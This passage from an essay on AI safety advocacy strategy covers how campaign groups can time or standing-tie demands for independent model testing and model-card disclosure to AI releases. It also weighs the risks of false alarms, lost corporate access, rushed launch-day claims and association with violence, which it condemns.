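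A campaign's message may matter more than its timing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes an experiment with 3,467 British adults, in which reading about human extinction did less to make people willing to act than any other AI harm in the study. It contrasts the London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and a town can refuse one building more easily than a country can stop an industry. Still, a group that struggles to draw people to a protest should probably try changing its message before changing the date.

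### A release in about three months

Suppose a newspaper reports that a developer will release a new model in about three months. Two groups hear the news. One is new, with six volunteers and almost no money. The other has paid staff, contacts at the company and a record of completed campaigns. Both think the launch is equally likely to come in any week between 8 and 18 weeks from now.

Suppose also that the company settles its outside testing six weeks before launch and can change the model card until one week before. The groups don't know these deadlines, but they could roughly estimate them from earlier releases. A request for testing made in week 4 has an 80% chance of arriving in time. By week 8 the chance is 40%, and by week 12 it is zero. A request about the model card has a 90% chance in week 8 and a 50% chance in week 12.

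The new group should ask for the card, because the company can easily grant that request, even if it comes late. The group might ask the company to publish the card on release day and to name everyone outside the company who tested the model, with dates. The established group can try for more, and might ask the company to give a government testing institute four weeks with the model and to show the results to the executives who approve the release. It should first check that the institute has the staff to do the testing.

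| Time | New group | Established group |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Sends its request to the company's policy staff | Writes privately to the executives who approve releases and asks for a reply in two weeks |
| Week 2 | Publishes the request and asks better-known groups and politicians to sign it | If the answer is no, publishes the request and tells customers and investors about it |
| Weeks 3 to 8 | Collects the company's earlier promises and model cards | Adds pressure in stages, but keeps half its budget |
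| Launch | Publishes a one-page comparison of the card with the request, and protests if it wants attention | Asks the institute what access it had, and carries out its threat if the company gave none |
| Following month | Sends the same request for the next model | Asks the company to make the testing a permanent rule |

Under the model of Fioretti and colleagues, an unknown group should seek attention first. But an email costs almost nothing, so the new group can make its request early and still protest on launch day. It has to choose between dates only when it spends a lot of money. The established group faces that choice sooner, so it keeps half its budget in reserve. If it spent everything by week 8 and the launch slipped to week 18, the company could wait out the campaign.

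The established group's private deadline may also run out just as the company settles its testing, which would happen in week 2 if the launch comes in week 8. The group should include a second, smaller request in its first letter, such as giving the institute access before general release, even for less than four weeks. If the company agrees to either request, the group should say so publicly and stop its pressure. Otherwise the company would have little reason to agree next time.

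The steps in this calendar come from campaigns about food, clothing and timber, where groups could usually see whether a company was still selling the product. No group is known to have tried the calendar on an AI release, and the six-week figure could easily be wrong.

### Tying the demand to an event

A group can avoid guessing the date by tying its threat to the release itself, in a standing demand that applies to every release until the company meets it. It might say:

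*Before you offer the public any model that you describe as your most capable, give an independent institute four weeks to test it. On release day, publish who tested it and when. If you don't, we will ask universities not to sign new contracts with you until you do.*

The company can meet this demand without revealing its plans, and a postponement doesn't make the group look foolish. The universities can agree in advance on what they would do.

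Outsiders have to be able to see the event that triggers a demand, so a demand about internal use needs either a company promise to disclose that use or an employee willing to speak about it. The wording also has to close easy loopholes, such as calling a public release a "preview", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A group could make the same demand of every large developer and promise to direct its campaign at the first one to violate it. Agreeing would then put a company at less of a disadvantage to its rivals, and no company would want to be the first violator. But a company that expected a rival to violate the demand first could ignore it for a while. The group would also have to monitor several companies.

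Leicht's criticism also applies to standing demands, since a good test in January may be useless by December. The group could name the institute and let it choose the tests, as the chicken campaigners let a certifier choose the breeds. The group could review the rest of its demand twice a year. The universities would also have to stay interested for as long as the demand stands.

### False alarms, lost access and rushed claims

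Campaigners who announce that a dangerous release is days away will look unreliable if it doesn't happen, and supporters may not turn out the next time. A group can reduce this risk by saying only what it knows, for example that a newspaper expects a launch this month, which remains true if the launch slips. People who warn of catastrophe have a harder problem, because they can look unreliable after an uneventful release even if their warning was reasonable. A model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster would usually cause none. Still, a group that uses its most urgent language for every model will have nothing stronger to say about a more dangerous one.

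A group that criticizes a company publicly can also lose its meetings with that company. Qureshi writes that after OpenAI's subpoena to Encode's lawyer drew wide attention, Revanur had to decide how hard to push back against a company she expected to negotiate with for years. Different groups could do the negotiating and the protesting, as often happens in animal welfare. Leicht doubts that this would work in AI safety, because many of the groups have the same donors, and opponents can easily link them. A group should also consider what its meetings have achieved. If two years of them have changed nothing at the company, losing them would matter less than the group thinks.

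Rushed claims are a particular danger on launch day, when journalists want comments within hours and the company knows far more about its model than anyone else. Anyone can immediately check whether a model card exists and whether it names outside testers. Finding out whether the model is dangerous takes longer, and if advocates get it wrong, the company can talk about their error instead. It makes sense to publish the model card findings first and hold the technical claims until somebody has tested them.

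Urgent language may have worse effects on a few people. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had written about the risk of extinction and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One case can't show that the group's warnings contributed to the attack, and Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet. Da Rui and Fournes still consider any association with violence potentially catastrophic for the movement, and promise to disown anyone who advocates it. A campaign that tells its supporters time is running out should also give them something peaceful and useful to do that week.
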